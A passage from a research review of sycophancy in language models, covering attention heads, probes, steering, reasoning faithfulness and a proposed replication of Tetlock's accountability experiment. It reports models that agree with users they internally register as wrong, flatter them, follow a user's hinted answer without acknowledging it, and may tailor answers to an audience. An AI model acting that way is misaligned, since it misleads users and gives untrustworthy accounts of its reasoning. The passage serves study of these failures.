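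Chen and colleagues also compared Llama with its pretrained version. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both. Later training more than doubled the effect of the heads that carry the opinion but barely changed the heads that retrieve answers. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' evidence that models already lean towards a suggested answer after pretraining.

### Does the model register that the user is wrong?

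Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that when models agree with a user's mistake, they register the error internally rather than failing to detect it. The evidence comes from twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with correct and incorrect opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were on both lists, with a median of 67%.

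In Gemma 2 2B, silencing the shared heads raised agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging separate statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads apparently help the model disagree with users who are wrong. Pandey also reports stable accuracy for Qwen3 8B, but it was 50% both before and after. If half the statements were true, that is no better than guessing, so the result can't show that silencing preserved any knowledge.

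The title also overstates the evidence. Pandey compared averages over prompts with correct and incorrect users, and these averages combine cases where the model resisted the user with cases where it agreed. The error signal could therefore be strong mainly when the model resists. To show that a model registers an error and agrees anyway, researchers would need to find the signal in the answers where it agreed. Chen and colleagues make a related criticism, that these heads probably reflect whether a claim is true rather than what the user believes.

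The two accounts are compatible, because some heads could register that hydrogen is the wrong answer while others direct the model to the option the user named. Pandey's comparison of two versions of Llama 70B is consistent with this. Meta's update to the later training cut agreement with wrong users from 39% to 3.5%, but the proportion of shared heads fell only from 79% to 71%.

### Facts, opinions and praise

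Most of this research uses questions with correct answers, so it may not explain why a model tells a conservative what she wants to hear about abortion. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared factual and opinion conversations. In both, the user pushed back, either after the model had corrected a false claim (factual) or after it had stayed neutral (opinion). They trained a probe on each kind of conversation and tested it on both kinds. A score of 1 means the probe perfectly separates replies that give in from replies that don't, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

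| Model | Probe trained on | Score on facts | Score on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Agreement about opinions and agreement about facts look similar inside Gemma but quite different inside Llama. Steering gave the same result. In Llama, steering with the direction from opinion conversations changed the rate of agreement with opinions by 59 percentage points, compared with 19 for the direction from factual conversations.

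Baez and colleagues recorded the activity at the end of each reply, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting that the model had just written something like "you're right". Steering is better evidence, because it changes what the model writes. Pandey also found that agreement on contested claims involved many of the same heads as agreement on facts, but the directions were almost unrelated, and silencing the heads had small, inconsistent effects. None of these studies traced what happens when a model's only information about the user is their political group.

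Praise for the user appears to be separate from agreement with either true or false claims. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, their similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer.

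Steering Qwen3 30B along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the other two behaviours by at most 1.0 point on average. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and the other two behaviours by at most 7.9. A developer could therefore stop a model from flattering users without stopping it from agreeing with their mistakes.

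The separation between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret. The researchers used simple claims, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, and the two kinds differ only in whether the claim is true, so the model might just be distinguishing true claims from false ones. The model also almost never agreed with a false claim before steering. This part of the study therefore shows how to produce sycophancy in the model, but not how it normally arises.

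Steering is often less selective than this. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction that reduced agreement with false statements also reduced agreement with true ones, although the model's activity distinguished the two. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made directions for personas such as a sceptic and a judge reduce sycophancy about as well as directions designed to do so. Much of steering's effect may be a change in the model's general readiness to disagree. The search for a single direction can also fail, as it did in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026).

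### Does written reasoning admit the user's influence?

Most users can't inspect a model's internal activity, but many can read the steps it writes before answering. If those steps mentioned the user's opinion whenever it changed the answer, users could correct for it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models mention such influences by adding various kinds of hint to questions. Models followed hints about what the user wanted to hear 45.5% of the time, more often than any other kind, and acknowledged them 43.6% of the time. If the second figure applies to the answers that followed the hint, models followed these hints without acknowledging them in about a quarter of cases.

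Even when a model's reasoning mentions the user's opinion, it may not disclose that the opinion influenced the answer. The reasoning can go on to give an independent-looking argument for the same answer, or mention the opinion only to reject it. A stricter test would check whether the reasoning gives the opinion as a reason for the answer.

The written steps can still affect what the model concludes. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and looked for sentences whose removal made a correct answer more likely. In all four, agreement developed as the model wrote rather than being settled by the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the models had to answer immediately, so the user's opinion could act only within the layers. A model that reasons in writing has more opportunities to go wrong, but it also produces text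 that someone can check.

People's explanations have a similar weakness. A student who moved towards her partner's view without noticing could sincerely list her reasons without mentioning him.

### Does a model have a view of its own?

To say that a user changed a model's answer, researchers need to know what the model would have answered otherwise. One objection is that there may be no single such answer. A model can argue fluently for or against the death penalty. Its reply to a question that reveals nothing about the user may be just one of many it can produce, and no more its own view than its reply to a conservative.

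But a baseline can be the answer a model gives consistently across neutral wordings; it doesn't have to be a hidden belief. Chen and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly in its original form, after each of three swaps of the options' letters, and after each of three swaps of their contents. If a model passes all seven checks, its answer is stable enough that when it changes after the user gives an opinion, we can say the opinion changed it. Carro and colleagues did something similar for opinions, keeping only the questions on which models' answers stayed the same after rewording.

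Suppose a researcher asks a model about the death penalty in twenty neutral ways, and it opposes the penalty in nineteen. If it then supports the penalty when the user is conservative, it has departed from a stable answer. If it had opposed the penalty in only eleven, it would have had no settled view to depart from. The researcher could still measure how much the user's politics changed the split, and could do so without a neutral baseline by comparing answers to liberals with answers to conservatives. Bhalla and Gligorić take this approach by comparing a model's answers to opposite suggestions.

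A model that assumed a liberal academic was asking would slant its answers to all twenty wordings the same way, so consistent answers don't prove that a baseline is free of an assumed audience. But Törnberg and Schimmel's neutral descriptions had only a small effect, which suggests that the default lean is fairly stable.

It is a stronger claim to say that a model holds one view and states another, and it needs evidence from inside the model. For factual questions, Pandey's error signal could be that evidence. The death penalty is a matter of opinion, so there is no factual error to detect. Researchers would first have to find internal activity that predicts the model's stance across many neutral conversations, then show that this activity stays the same when the stated answer changes.

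The objection applies to people too. Many of the 1989 students had probably never settled on a view of university tuition, and nobody knows what any one of them would have said without an audience. Researchers can, however, ask the same model the same question with and without the user cue, as many times as they like.

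## Do the human findings carry over to trained models?

Tetlock's predictions came from a theory about people who want a partner's respect and would rather not think harder than necessary. A model may have neither trait, so the predictions may not carry over, even though models are convenient subjects for testing them.

### Reasons to expect the same pattern

Approval has shaped both people and language models, and both can work out what an audience thinks. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models which answer the user wanted to hear, the models' guesses changed sharply with the user's political party.

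Models might also reproduce Tetlock's patterns because of the text they learn from, even if nobody had ever rated their answers. People write differently for different readers, and their text often reveals who the reader is. A candidate may describe the same bill differently in letters to a gun club and a teachers' union. A network trained to predict the next word of both letters will do better if it learns how the argument depends on the reader. It could learn preemptive self-criticism in the same way, because someone writing for a sceptical stranger will probably concede more than someone writing for friends.

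Some of the human effects are small, which weakens this argument. For example, the extra complexity people show before a stranger may be hard to detect in text by millions of writers who also differ in skill, subject and mood.

### Reasons to expect something different

The student expects a conversation, while a model follows habits from its training. Those habits need not depend on what is at stake now, and they may suit the raters better than the present user. Many users also read an answer and leave without asking for reasons. A prompt can announce a later discussion, but the model has only that sentence to go on, whereas the student believes the announcement partly because she is sitting in a laboratory with an experimenter.

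Tetlock's premise about saving effort may not apply to models either. A model without a reasoning stage does roughly the same amount of computation per token whether its answer is lazy or careful.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested whether more written reasoning protects models from human biases. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. Anchoring was as strong with the most reasoning the researchers observed as with none, although a small change to the prompt did affect it. They concluded that the comparison with fast and slow human thinking is useful for generating hypotheses, but that its central prediction failed.

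This difference may matter less than it seems, because saving effort didn't explain the 1989 students' shifts well either. A model with no effort to save could still shift its stated views as they did.

### How well do models reproduce human experiments?

Psychologists have a practical interest in this question because a model that answered like a person could replace human participants at lower cost. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models play the participants in four classic studies. Recent models reproduced the findings of three, including Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. In the fourth, which tested whether the average of many people's guesses is close to the truth, some models' guesses were unrealistically accurate.

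Later projects were much larger. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three models. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4's success rate in this work was 73 to 81% for main effects, where one factor changes the outcome, and 46 to 63% for interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

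*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) found a wider gap in media research. It used more than 19,000 simulated participants, according to *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025). They reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%).

The figures for interactions matter most here, because in the 1989 experiment the audience's effect depended on whether students wrote or rated first. A model could therefore reproduce the simple shift toward the audience's views without reproducing anything that distinguishes Tetlock's findings from ordinary agreeableness. Interactions also replicate less often in people, partly because they require larger samples, so a single failure with a model wouldn't prove much.

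Larger and newer models tend to be better at reproducing human results. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters reproduced three of nine experiments on business operations, while the version with 72 billion reproduced seven.

But a model can succeed at this by predicting what people do. A model prompted to play a student may correctly predict that the student would shift, yet not shift when it answers as itself. Its training data may also include the original paper.

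*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tried to separate these possibilities with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, several people working for the experimenter gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of participants went along with them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never went along when the prompt described this only as a group task, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, stating the correct answer and then overriding it. With invented symbols instead of lines, the figure was 39.2%. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either description.

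gpt-oss conformed strongly when the prompt named the experiment but not otherwise, so testing it only with the name would have been misleading. The name may have worked as an instruction, or the model may have recognised the study and acted out its result. In both cases, the conformity was not due to group pressure alone.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, object to replacing human participants with models at all. When they made small wording changes that greatly changed a question's meaning, models' answers differed notably from people's. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in psychological studies. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against people in every new application. That seems right for accountability too, because the human findings can suggest what to look for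 in models but can't show whether models behave the same way.

### Four explanations for the same shift

If a model moves towards a conservative user's view on the death penalty, at least four explanations would predict that shift, and further tests could distinguish each from the others.

| Explanation | Why the model agrees | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Learned approval-seeking | Raters rewarded agreement | Training on real ratings increases the shift, but training on the same pairs of answers with winners chosen by coin toss does not |
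| Imitation | People in the training text often agree in similar exchanges | The shift shrinks or reverses where people usually argue, such as a debate forum, although the user's views are the same |
| Implied request | The model treats the cue as a request for a tailored answer | The shift disappears when the user asks for the answer that anyone else would get |
| Evidence | The user's view is information about the right answer | The shift depends on how reliable the user is, and merely hoping for an answer has no effect |

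Training data gives some support to the approval-seeking explanation. In all three model families in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, answers labelled "better" matched the models' internal direction for agreement more closely than answers labelled "worse". But preference training can't be the whole cause, because these models already agreed with users before it. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most (by 11.7 percentage points) after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This training is meant to reward answers that pass a check, so none of the four explanations obviously predicts the rise.

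Imitation better fits the fact that agreement appears early. The three models also saw 7 to 43 times as many training examples in the example-answer stage as in the preference stage. In each family, the four datasets that most strongly activated the direction for agreement came from the example answers. But this is only a correlation, and ratings may still have shaped the models that wrote many of the examples.

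An implied request is harder to rule out, because the cue and the request often come in the same sentence. Törnberg and Schimmel's conservative prompt began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." A model could treat this as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this explains everything, partly because the models that leaned furthest left without a cue moved furthest right with it (a correlation of 0.80 across six models).

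That argument is weak, because a model that simply obeyed would end up at about the same conservative answer wherever it started, so a model that started further left would also move further. Their better evidence is that the answers also shifted, though less, when the person asking was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. An employer's name sounds much less like an instruction. GPT-4.1 also kept favouring the user in Christian and Mazor's disputes after they told it to ignore which person was the user.

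*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) separately scores whether a model obeys an instruction to support or challenge a statement and whether it agrees with a belief the user has stated. The most useful prompts would put the two in conflict, for example by having a conservative ask for the case against her own view.

Yao and colleagues provide the best test of the evidence explanation. They found that pretrained models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was almost always wrong. Later training rarely changed how models ranked such sources. The order was the same in 196 of 200 comparisons between pretrained models and their final versions.

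Other results fit this explanation poorly. A user who insisted on an answer moved the models more than a professor who calmly stated one. Just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. Some apparent agreement may therefore be a response to the letter B appearing in the prompt, regardless of approval or evidence. Any experiment on user cues needs to control for the effect of mentioning an option.

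Models also gave the same words more weight once they had answered. When "I think the answer is B" came with the question, models that had been through later training switched to B on 12 to 52% of the questions whose answers they had known. When the user wrote it after seeing the model's answer, they switched on 61 to 100%. Someone who has seen an answer and still disagrees provides slightly stronger evidence. But OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers, which would make sense only if the user were almost never wrong. Qwen 2.5 more reasonably switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers. Different explanations can therefore apply to different models, or to the same model at different points in a conversation.

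### A habit or a goal?

Even if ratings caused the shift, the model need not be trying to win approval. Training may have just made conservative answers more likely when the user shows signs of being conservative. Or it may have given the model something closer to a goal of pleasing the user, which would also affect its answers in situations unlike its training. Ordinary prompts can't distinguish these explanations, because agreement usually pleases people and so both usually predict the same answer.

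A researcher could instead test a case where agreeing with the user is less likely to win her approval. Suppose the user is conservative, and the prompt mentions in passing that she gives her best reviews to assistants who challenge her. A model with a simple habit of agreeing would still give a conservative answer, while a model that pursued approval would challenge her. A single challenge could reflect another habit, since models have seen many requests for honest criticism. The evidence would be stronger if a model gave the answer that wins approval in several unfamiliar situations, each requiring a different kind of answer.

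Other behaviour would also point to a goal:

- The model looks up the user's political profile before it answers, although the question doesn't require it.
- It gives up some of its score on an assigned task in order to please her.
- It tailors its answer only when she will see it.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad looked for the last of these on factual questions and did not find it. Carro and colleagues' debaters did seek a judge's approval, but only after the researchers told them to win.

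People also shift their views out of habit. A student who moves towards her partner's view without noticing isn't deliberately seeking his approval, so the comparison with people would still hold even if models shifted their views only out of habit.

### How to run the 1989 experiment on a model

A direct test would keep the four original audiences and add two groups of prompts, one mentioning a liberal and the other a conservative, that say nobody will ask the model to explain itself. In the 1989 study, every student who knew their partner's politics also had to justify their views to that partner. Models shift towards a user's politics even when they aren't asked for reasons, so without the added groups, researchers could mistake a response to the political cue for an effect of accountability.

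The researchers would also keep both orders, writing before rating and rating before writing, and would promise the model in the prompt that its partner will see only the ratings. Models with a hidden reasoning stage could think before rating in either order, so the researchers should use models that can answer without one. At the end they should ask the model whom it expects to talk to, as Tetlock and colleagues asked their students.

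Comparing a model before and after preference training is a start toward testing the effect of ratings, but any further training could cause a difference. A cleaner method would be to take a model that has learned from example answers, then train one copy on real human ratings and another on the same pairs of answers with winners chosen by coin toss. The pretrained version would show how much of the pattern was there before the model learned from example answers or ratings.

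Such comparisons are practical. Yao and colleagues tested pretrained and finished models with and without a chat format, and the format neither created nor removed the behaviour they were studying. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked yielding to users across 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages. In each trial, the researchers inserted a verdict on a moral dispute as the assistant's own answer, and the user then gave an opinion, objected or wrote a neutral line. They ran every trial with each of the two verdicts. Inserting ratings in the same way would let a researcher test how a model defends a liberal or a conservative position, regardless of its own leaning.

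*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* suggests further precautions. The prompt should not name the experiment, and some of the policies should be invented, so that the model can't just recall Tetlock's results. The researchers should also count refusals in every condition. In a study that the prompt named, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between two groups 23.8% of the time when it had no assigned personality and about 2% of the time when it had one. Comparing only the answers it gave would have meant comparing different sets of tasks.

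Forty answers from one model usually differ much less from each other than answers from forty students do. A small shift could therefore produce a very large effect size, so researchers should report shifts in points on the scale. They should also use hundreds of issues and several models instead of thousands of repetitions.

### Which results would support transfer?

The 1989 results give four things to look for in a model:

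- **Known audience:** The gap between the liberal and conservative audiences is larger when the model expects to justify its views than when the prompt only mentions the other person's politics. If the gaps are equal, the model is responding to the cue, and accountability adds nothing.
- **Order:** The gap appears mainly when the model writes before rating. If it is just as large when the model rates first, the model fits Tetlock's original theory better than his students did.
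- **Unknown audience:** Expecting a stranger makes the model's thoughts more complex than expecting nobody, without making them much longer or changing its ratings.
- **Commitment:** Once the model has rated the policies, expecting to justify those ratings makes its thoughts less complex.

A shift towards the known audience without the other results would be weak support for transfer, because all four explanations predict it. The clearest evidence against transfer would be that announcing a discussion changes neither the model's ratings nor the complexity of its responses in any condition, even though the model correctly names the expected audience.

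If the full pattern already appears in the pretrained version, the model probably learned it from human writing. If it appears only in the copy trained on real ratings, approval is the better explanation. If the copy trained on coin-toss ratings shows it as well, further training of almost any kind may be enough to produce it.

The researchers should also give the same script to a new group of people, because the 1989 experiment has no direct replication. If today's students don't show the pattern, a model that doesn't show it either may be behaving as they do.
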